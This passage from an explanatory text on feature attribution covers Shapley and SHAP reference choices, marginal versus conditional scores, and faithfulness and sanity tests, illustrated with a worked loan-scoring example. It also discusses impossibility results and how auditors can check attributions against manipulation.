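| 2 late payments, income 40, doesn't rent | 70 | 0 | +10 | +5 | +15 |

Changing the reference can even change the sign of an attribution. An income of 30 thousand counts against the applicant when compared with someone who earns 40 thousand, but in the applicant's favour when compared with someone who earns nothing. All four rows are correct, because each explains the difference between the applicant's score of 85 and the score of that row's reference applicant.

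Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference. If grading software gives a student a B+, the useful comparison is probably with work that got an A-, not with everybody's work. They also explain why a model rejected a high-income borrower on the lending site Lending Club, whose predicted default score was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, recently opened accounts got an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, the accounts got 0.11 and the other three features got 0.02 or 0.03 each. The model accepted only 15 per cent of applicants, so the first comparison was mostly with other rejected people.

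### Common references

| Reference | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros, or a black image | Why not the prediction for an input of zeros? | Zero may be a meaningful or dangerous value, and black pixels get no score |
| The average of every feature | Why not the prediction for average values? | No real case may look like this (nobody is 0.4 of a renter) |
| Random noise | Why not the prediction for an input without a pattern? | Most of the values may be unrealistic |
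| Random cases from the data | Why not the usual prediction? | Positive and negative scores can cancel out |
| A blurred copy of the image | Why not the prediction for the same picture without its detail? | Smooth areas tend to get less than edges and fine texture |
| A chosen group | Why not the prediction for these cases? | A feature that the whole group shares with the case gets no score |
| A case on the decision boundary | Why did the decision fall on this side? | Many different cases lie on the boundary |

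Zero is the default reference in many programs, but it often causes problems. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, so if the reference is also 0, blood sugar gets a score of zero. Likewise, a black reference gives the black parts of a killer whale a score of zero, and a reference of any other single colour does the same to objects of that colour. Using many training images as references and averaging the scores avoids this problem, but it takes more computation to get a stable result.

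The choice of reference affects how well an attribution performs in tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with a measure that is higher when the top-scoring pixels matter most to the network. The result was 0.16 with an all-zero image as the reference, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy. But tests like this also have to replace pixels with something, so a good result may partly reflect a match between the reference and the replacement. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred reference did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

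Comparing with a chosen group works well when the reader has a definite alternative in mind. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains predictions for microscope slides of tissue, which the model receives as many small patches. For slides with a tumour, it takes reference patches from slides without one. Using an average patch as the reference favoured whichever class was more common in the data, and random patches could come from other tumour slides, which hid the relevant differences. The non-tumour reference gave clearer heat maps, but it can explain only why the model predicted a tumour, not why it predicted one type of tumour rather than another.

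*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a neutral reference, defined as a case on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. If the lender refuses everyone above 70, the last two reference applicants in the loan table are both on the boundary, yet late payments score 25 with one and 0 with the other. Neutrality alone therefore doesn't determine the score. Morasso and colleagues add a criterion for choosing one boundary case for each input, but they have tested the method only on small synthetic datasets.

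### Comparing with many cases at once

Merrick and Taly prove that when SHAP fills in missing features from its background cases, each feature's score is the average of its scores against each case. If everyone in the lender's reference group had no late payments and earned 40 thousand, but half were non-renters and half renters, late payments would get (25 + 30) / 2 = 27.5 points and renting would get 2.5.

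Averaging can also hide a feature's effect. If half the group earned 20 thousand and half 40 thousand, income would score −5 against some members and +5 against the others, averaging to 0. Merrick and Taly found a similar effect when they explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average score of 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, but it had the largest score, positive or negative, in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly advise analysts to look at the spread of the scores before relying on the mean, or to sort the references into groups that give similar scores.

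A small sample of references adds random error. With 100 references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval shrank to 0.0 to 5.1. Yet KernelSHAP's software at the time warned users against using more than 100 references.

Drawing every value at random from its possible range is even riskier. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, this method attributed almost the whole difference (−0.79) to capital gains, although over 90 per cent of people in the data have none. A random draw from the range is almost never exactly zero, so the method compared the person with a population in which almost everyone has capital gains.

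### Two meanings of "absent"

With a single reference applicant, the features outside the set S in the Shapley formula simply take the reference values. With a whole population as the reference, there are two common definitions of an absent feature:

- marginal (or interventional): v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- conditional (or observational): v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S contains the known values of the case being explained, R is the set of absent features, and E is an average over the population. The marginal version keeps the known values and fills in the absent ones from all cases. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known values.

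Suppose borrowers earn 40 thousand on average, but renters earn 32 thousand. If an analyst knows only that the applicant rents, the marginal version fills in incomes that average 40, so the income term contributes nothing. The conditional version fills in renters' incomes, which add 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. The attribution to renting then includes some of the effect of low income.

The difference is clearest when one feature is a copy of another. Let a model have two inputs but use only the first, so that f = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 or −1 equally often, so the average prediction is 0. For a case in which both are 1, the values are:

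| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes before or after x₂, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first reveals the other and adds 1, and the later one adds nothing, so each averages 1/2 over the two orders. A weaker correlation shifts less of the score to x₂. If the correlation were 0.5, a formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) would give x₁ a score of 0.75 and x₂ a score of 0.25.

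### The argument for the marginal version

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a version of the copy example to argue that conditional scores are wrong for describing a model, because they give credit to an input that the model ignores. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that trying to improve on them by estimating the conditional averages better is a mistake.

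Their reasoning distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. An applicant's real income may be correlated with their payment record, but typing a different income into the lender's software doesn't change the entry for late payments. Entering a number is an intervention on the program, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. This leads to the marginal formula without assuming anything about what causes what outside the computer.

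Janzing and colleagues also report experiments on linear models in which marginal scores came closer than conditional scores to the true contributions. This is weak evidence for marginal scores, because the researchers defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is what the marginal formula gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional scores depart from marginal ones, not which are right.

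Merrick and Taly give a better reason to care about this choice. In their example, a removal company's model recommends every man and no woman, and all the good lifters in the company's data are men. A man who lifts well gets a recommendation 0.1 above average. Conditional scores split this equally between being male and lifting well, so an auditor would think that ability played a part. Marginal scores assign 0.1 to being male and 0 to lifting.

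### The argument for the conditional version

The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on inputs that could never occur. Rozenfeld's example is a driving licence held by someone under 16, which can arise when an analyst combines one person's age with other people's values for the remaining features. In the copy example, the marginal value for x₂ depends on inputs with x₂ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Such cases don't appear in the training data, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer trains a model to discriminate against real people but give harmless predictions for the unrealistic combinations, so that its LIME or KernelSHAP explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

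Another example has three models, which predict x₁, x₂ and the average of the two. They give the same answer for every case in the data because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there. Their marginal scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), while their conditional scores are always (1/2, 1/2). Three different explanations may seem unnecessary to somebody who only wants to know how the model treats the people it is used on. But an engineer who wants to know what happens when the sensor for x₂ breaks needs the marginal scores.

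However, conditional averages are harder to calculate. Few earlier borrowers, if any, have exactly 2 late payments, a rented home and an income of 30 thousand, so the analyst has to estimate the average with a statistical model, and that statistical model's errors affect the scores.

### Does the purpose decide?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general. They trained a model on Lending Club data and simulated applicants who set their features to the average one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much more when applicants followed the marginal scores. As they acknowledge, this result is close to true by definition for a linear model like theirs.

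They then simulated a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. The gene measurements came from real patients with leukaemia, and the simulated response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They used a type of model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. This would be useful to a biologist who needs candidates for the next experiment, even though the scores don't describe the model accurately. Switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped.

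Giving credit to an unused feature can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Their model didn't use body mass index, but body mass index still got a conditional score because it is correlated with the features the model did use. A sensitive feature that a developer left out could show up in the same way, though a simple correlation check might also reveal it.

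*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to Chen and colleagues' view that most applications call for marginal scores. It argues that being "true to the model" means considering the model apart from the population it is used on, which reveals little about its effects on real people. The objection is fair for questions about impact, but it doesn't make the conditional score a better description of what the lender's formula calculates.

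Rozenfeld disagrees and regards the conditional version as unsound. For two features, Rozenfeld shows that conditional scores equal the average of the scores under two incompatible causal stories. In the copy example, one story has x₁ determining x₂, which gives scores of 1 and 0, and the other has x₂ determining x₁, which gives 0 and 1. The average is 1/2 each, although neither story may be true. Rozenfeld treats impossible inputs as a practical problem that better data or models can partly remedy. This argument is persuasive if the scores are meant to describe causes, but less so if they are meant only to show what a feature's value would lead one to expect.

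More recent work uses causal knowledge to assign the scores. Bucur (2025) compares ways to divide the credit when one feature affects another. Suppose a model adds 10 points per late payment and ignores income. An applicant has 2 more late payments than average, and a low income accounts for 1 of them. Marginal scores give late payments 20 points and income 0, while conditional scores give them 15 and 5. A rule that credits the root cause gives 10 to each. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that scores based only on observed data can reflect spurious associations even with two features, and uses a causal diagram to correct the scores. The correction depends on the diagram being accurate, which the lender would have to justify separately.

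In practice, the choice often depends on the software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default but also offer a version that follows the paths through the trees. It also reports that packages such as shapr estimate conditional averages. A third variant fills in each absent feature separately, which also breaks the links among the absent features and creates even more impossible inputs. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still rated its explanations the clearest, so clarity does not show that the inputs make sense.

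### Matching the reference to the question

The reader's question should determine the reference. A refused applicant who asks why others got a loan needs a comparison with accepted applicants, and a pathologist who asks what looks abnormal needs a comparison with healthy tissue. The reference must also differ from the case in any feature the reader asks about. An auditor who wants to know whether renting counts against people will learn nothing from a reference group of renters. A lender could choose such a group to keep renting out of its explanations, so it is safer to choose the reference before seeing the scores.

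Marginal scores suit questions about what the model does with its inputs, as long as the analyst checks how many of the filled-in cases are implausible. Conditional scores suit questions about what information a feature carries in a given population. If the two scores differ a lot, correlated features are probably the reason, and the analyst should report both scores or merge those features.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for published studies includes the reference and the definition of absence. The lender can cover both in a short note by describing the reference applicant, giving that person's risk score and explaining that absent features take that person's values. For a comparison with a group, the lender should also report the number of cases, how the analyst selected them, their average prediction and a margin of error for each score. For conditional scores, the lender should also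 explain how the analyst estimated the averages.

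## Checking the scores against the model

The loan scores of 25, 5 and 5 sum to 35, but so would scores of 5, 25 and 5, so a correct total doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. Nor does plausibility, which is researchers' term for how convincing an explanation looks. Suppose the lender's model didn't use late payments and rated people by postcode. An explanation that listed late payments first would look plausible to a loan officer but be unfaithful. The officer might mistake a faithful explanation, with postcode listed first, for a software fault.

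The officer could not settle the matter by looking more closely. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the model or the explanation method has gone wrong. Tests with human readers, covered in a later section, therefore can't replace a check against the model.

The scores can seldom be compared with a right answer, because nobody knows how much each pixel contributed to the output of a large network. Even in the loan formula, where nothing is hidden, the score of 25 depends on the rule for splitting the 10 joint points.

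Researchers test the scores by checking for effects they would expect if the scores were right. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with relevant measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. According to Deng and colleagues, no evaluation strategy in the field is widely accepted as objective.

### Deleting and inserting features

The deletion test resets features to their reference values and measures how far the prediction falls. Resetting the loan features one at a time gives the drops of 30, 10 and 5 calculated earlier, which total 45, while the gap is 35. The drop from a single deletion can therefore differ from the feature's attribution score, even when the software has calculated that score correctly.

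A fairer test also resets several features together and compares each drop with the sum of their scores. The loan table allows seven such comparisons:

| Features reset | Actual drop | Drop expected from 25, 5, 5 | Drop expected from 30, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Renter | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Income | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Late payments and renter | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Late payments and income | 35 | 30 | 35 |
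| Renter and income | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| All three | 35 | 35 | 45 |

The average squared error, called infidelity, is 14.3 for the Shapley values and 28.6 for the single-deletion scores. If the tester uses only the first three rows, the error is 16.7 for the Shapley values and zero for the single-deletion scores, so the choice of deletions can change which method has the lower error.

Most studies of images and text use curves instead. A deletion curve removes features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and a steep early fall counts in favour of the explanation. An insertion curve starts from the reference and restores the features in the same order, so a steep early rise is good. In the loan example, renting and income tie at +5, and the tester has to put one of them second:

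| Order | Risk score during deletion | Risk score during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, renter, income | 85, 55, 55, 50 | 50, 70, 80, 85 |
| Late payments, income, renter | 85, 55, 50, 50 | 50, 70, 75, 85 |
| Income, renter, late payments | 85, 80, 70, 50 | 50, 55, 55, 85 |

Both curves show that the order in the last row is bad. But deletion gives a better result with income second, and insertion gives a better result with renting second, because renting matters only while the late payments are there. The curves also don't depend on the size of the scores, so 33, 1 and 1 would do as well as 25, 5 and 5.

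Such conflicts can also arise outside small examples. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The measures are infidelity, comprehensiveness (the drop in the model's output when the selected features are removed) and sufficiency (the drop when only those features remain). Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because a list of features can be read as different claims: that the prediction needed these features, that they were enough for it, or that the scores predict the effect of changes. An evaluator has to decide which claim applies in the explanation's setting before choosing a test.

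Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit refusals. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. They show that this choice builds in a particular faithfulness test, on which a notice does better if resetting more of its named factors goes with a larger drop in the score. A bank that adopts the procedure has therefore taken a side in the disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

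The conflict also appears in current benchmarks. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tests heat maps for networks that outline objects. Insertion ranked the methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broad maps. The study uses insertion only as a supplementary check.

### What deletion can miss

Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares produces an image unlike anything in most training sets, so the model's output may fall because the image is unusual, not because the network relied on the covered parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the scores to predict the effects of the kinds of input changes that appeared in training.

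The test can also be circular. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that scores features by setting them to zero should in theory score best when the test also sets features to zero. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method directly on the deletion and insertion curves, so it also reports results on other measures and averages its main results over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one number, and repeats its evaluation with a second way of altering the image.

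A random order is a useful control. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), masking parts of a sales history in attribution order worsened the forecast much faster than masking them at random. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Across five different draws of background cases, the gap ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and from 0.269 to 0.284 for insertion, so the result did not depend on one particular draw. However, beating a random order is a weak test, and the result shows only that the attribution order passes it.

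Curves based on the order of features can also look good when the scores have the wrong sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 internal features of a language model one by one and compared the effects with their SHAP scores. For a linear classifier, the size of a score was moderately related to the size of the effect, with a correlation of about 0.26. The correlation for direction was close to zero, at −0.05. The classifier's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

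### Retraining after removal

One way to handle strange inputs is to train a model on them. The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the highest-scoring features from every training example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted features carried information that the new model could not get from the remaining features.

But the scores describe the original model, not the retrained one. Suppose the lender's records also contain the number of reminders sent, which is almost the same as the number of late payments, and the loan formula uses only late payments. A model retrained without late payments would use reminders instead and predict nearly as well. The test would then make late payments look unimportant, although they account for 25 of the applicant's 35 points. The test also takes a lot of computation, and an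 outsider who can only query the model can't run it.

Later tests are designed to avoid retraining, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) traces their development. ROAD fills the removed area with estimated pixels because the area's outline can itself reveal the class. F-Fidelity and GOAR are meant to make the evaluation more robust to unnatural inputs. The video study's own test generates a new version of the input without the content in question and compares the result with that of randomly deleting the same amount.

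### Randomising the weights

Another test requires much less computation and checks whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the heat maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different from the trained network's.

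When the network's layers were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not. Combining Guided BackProp with Grad-CAM also produced maps that stayed the same. These unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost at once, but anyone judging by eye would have missed the change because the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had become random.

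In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

Passing these tests proves little. If faulty software reported −25, −5 and −5 for the loan applicant, the numbers would still change with the formula's coefficients, so they would pass. A failure is more informative but must also be interpreted carefully. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the data, and that Guided BackProp passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. There is separate evidence against Guided BackProp, though, because Deng and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that it mainly recovers the input image.

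The test result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image models, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which looks like a failure, but the top tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. Two other methods barely changed in cosine similarity despite strong deletion results, and the study treats those results with caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also uses the test only as a supplement. For one of its own methods, rank correlation was about 1.00 after a network's last three layers were randomised, while a measure of visual structure fell to about 0.5.

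### Models with known answers

Researchers can get around the lack of known correct attributions by building a task where they know which features matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* put a digit and a shape into the same image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and the maps did. The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues and the block animals of Sixt and colleagues, both described earlier, use the same approach.

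The weakness is that the builder knows the rule behind the labels but not the rule the network learned. The two can differ if the images contain a shortcut, so Sixt and colleagues also tested what their network relied on. A method that does well on two objects against a plain background can also do badly on a real photograph.

Even a model built from a known formula doesn't settle how to score interactions, as with the 10 joint points. It is safer to test only claims that hold under all the competing definitions. For example, if the formula doesn't use a column of random numbers, that column's marginal score should be zero.

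### When methods disagree

A common and seemingly easy check is to run a second method and see whether it agrees. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with which sign, but hardly any compared the sizes of the scores.

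Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on predictions about defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. Agreement varied enormously:

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, 7 features | All 15 pairs | Negative for multiple defendants in 10 pairs |
| News sentences, by word | LIME with the others | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News sentences, by word | KernelSHAP with the others | 0.2 to 0.4 |
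| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities, not because they conflict about the model. On the defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input. Agreement between the two pairs was poor because the first pair reports rates of change, while the second multiplies rates by a difference from the reference. Income in the loan example shows the same difference, with a gradient of −0.5 and an attribution score of +5. Using different references can also cause disagreement without a conflict about the model.

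In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements where it appeared and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and faithfulness checks are meant to prevent this. Of the 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work, half had personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

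Explanation methods can agree without describing the model correctly, because they may share a flaw or the model may have been trained to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models this way and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers can adjust.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better software can't remove. It applies to all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means additive, as the loan scores are. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

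The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that part of the reference lies outside the range the reader asks about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a few straight-line pieces further away, as ordinary neural networks are.

A feature's score may not show how a small change in that feature would affect the prediction. For example, two lending models might predict risk from income alone. In the first, risk falls steadily from 55 at an income of 30 thousand to 50 at 40 thousand. In the second, risk rises from 54 at 28 thousand to 56 at 32 thousand, then falls to 50 at 40 thousand. Both models give an applicant earning 30 thousand a risk of 55 and a reference income of 40 thousand a risk of 50, so any complete method must give income a score of +5 in both. But earning slightly more would lower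 the applicant's risk under the first model and raise it under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist: for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model has both. It follows that no rule for guessing the local behaviour from the score can be reliable for all the models. If sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers and specificity its guaranteed rate of correct "no" answers, then

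sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

The theorem rules out using the score alone to tell an applicant which way to change a feature, or to certify that a model ignores a watermark. It doesn't make +5 wrong as an account of the gap between the applicant and the reference. SHAP meets both conditions of the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

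Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tables and three image collections to see whether the worst case was typical. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images. One of the two tasks took a positive score as a sign that raising the feature raises the prediction, which is the misreading described with the loan table. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a common use of the scores than against the scores themselves.

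The attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model directly. The paper that proves the theorem also calculates how many queries this takes if the output can't change faster than some known rate. For example, if the output changes no faster than the feature, and a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent, five random queries detect the effect at least 92 per cent of the time. Testing ten features changed together takes about 20,000 queries.

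*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring groups of features can work in cases where scoring single features fails.

### The logic-based critique

A group around Joao Marques-Silva has argued since 2023 that the usual Shapley values are themselves misleading. Their smallest example, in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has two features that can each be 0 or 1:

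| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the case in the first row, x₁ = 1 guarantees a prediction of 1 whatever x₂ is. Yet x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. The average prediction is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises it by 0.25 to 1, but learning x₁ after x₂ lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects average to 0. Learning x₂ first adds 0.5 and learning it second adds nothing, which averages to 0.25.

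Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Here x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, so the scores rank the two features in the wrong order. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a case where an irrelevant feature has the largest score, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Later examples include models whose output changes smoothly.

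Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value of a set of features to 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses a simpler score, the share of the minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature.

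Suppose the lender refuses everyone above 70, and each feature can take only the two applicants' values. Late payments guarantee a refusal when combined with either renting or low income, but not alone. The corrected Shapley values are 2/3 for late payments and 1/6 each for the other two, and the simpler scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the limit drops to 60, late payments alone guarantee a refusal, and renting and income score 0 under both methods. Because these scores explain the decision rather than the 85 points, the score of a feature that adds points can drop to 0 when the lender changes its limit.

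The main reply in defence of SHAP is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and responds that it is unclear what the scores could then mean without being misleading. It adds that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had promised a contribution of 0 for a feature with no influence on the prediction.

The reply is stronger than the critics allow. In their example, x₂ does change the output when x₁ is 0, so it is not a null player in Shapley's sense. The same thing can happen with the loan formula when a renter with no late payments is compared with a non-renter who has two, both earning 40 thousand. Renting gets +5, although it makes no difference to the renter's score of 50. The +5 is correct as a share of the change from 70 to 50, but it would mislead almost anyone who took it as a reason for the renter's score.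 The critics are right about this second reading, which many people will make.

Other defenders, whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, cite SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that asking domain experts to confirm the scores is error-prone for complex models. Their own comparison is less decisive than they suggest. On 11 datasets they report "essentially no correlation" between SHAP's rankings and those of nuSHAP, their software for the corrected scores. Average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was near 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset on irises. Low overlap also doesn't show which tool serves a given reader better.

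### Explanations that somebody has tampered with

All of these checks are reliable only if nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Sarpong and Commey report that manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while hardly changing the prediction. Someone can alter the input slightly, or train the model to hide its discrimination, as in the attack described earlier. This is less surprising given the impossibility theorem, under which the score can vary while the model's behaviour near the case stays fixed. An auditor should therefore calculate the scores independently, choose the reference and the test cases, and not accept the lender's chart as evidence about its model.

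### Which checks to run

The cheap checks come first, since a method that fails them isn't worth a longer test.

| Step | On the loan model | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, with its reference | Late payments raised the score by 25 compared with the reference applicant | The sentence promises what will happen if the applicant changes something |
| 2. Repeat the calculation and check the total | 25, 5 and 5 again, with a sum of 35 | The total is off, or the order changes from run to run |
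| 3. Add a feature that the model ignores | A column of random numbers | Its marginal score is clearly different from zero |
| 4. Randomise the weights | Random numbers replace the coefficients | The scores, their signs and their order barely change |
| 5. Delete and insert features, with a random order as control | Deleting late payments first takes the score from 85 to 55 | The order does no better than chance, or the result reverses with another replacement value |
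| 6. Run a second method | Gradient times difference gives 30, 10 and 5 | Nobody can trace the difference to the definitions |
| 7. Query the model about any advice | With one late payment instead of two, the applicant scores 70 | The prediction moves against the advice or stays put |

If step 1 fails, the analyst should rewrite the sentence or use a counterfactual explanation. Failures in steps 2 to 4 usually come from the software, the sample size or the method, and the analyst should fix them before showing anyone the scores. A failure in step 5 may come from the test itself, so it is worth trying more natural replacements before dropping the method. If the methods in step 6 still conflict, the analyst should report both results. If the attribution score conflicts with the model's answer in step 7, the analyst should go with the model's answer.

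## Telling what drives a prediction from what causes an outcome

By querying its model, the lender can find out what the software would do with a different income, but not whether the applicant would repay. Everyday wording blurs this difference. These three sentences about the loan example sound much alike:

- The applicant's income of 30 thousand raised the risk score by 5 points, compared with an income of 40 thousand.
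- Entering an income of 40 thousand would lower the risk score from 85 to 80.
- Earning 40 thousand would make the applicant likelier to repay.

If the software calculated it correctly, the attribution score supports the sentence about the 5 points. It doesn't show how the prediction would change if somebody entered a different number, but running the model again with that number does. For income, the score and the change match because income has its own term in the formula. For late payments they differ, as described earlier.

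Both sentences about the risk score are legitimate causal claims. The formula is a program, so an analyst can change an input and see how the output changes without knowing anything about borrowers. Sarpong and Commey are a little too strict in saying that three statements from published papers all need strong assumptions about how the data arose: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution score, and that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself. The third statement does need such assumptions, but the first needs only the model and a comparison. The second usually fails simply because the score covers the whole difference from the reference, not one unit.

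The sentence about repaying concerns the applicant's life. Suppose people with secure jobs earn more and repay more reliably, and the lender doesn't record job security. Past borrowers with low incomes would then have defaulted more often, and a model that adds points for low income would predict well. An applicant who reached 40 thousand by working overtime would get a better risk score but might be no more likely to repay. The attribution score would be +5 whether repayment depended on job security or on income itself.

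Some software adds to the confusion by calling marginal scores "interventional". *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) explains that the intervention changes the model's inputs, as if no feature influenced any other. In reality, though, a higher income might have prevented one of the applicant's late payments.

### A large score for an unrelated feature

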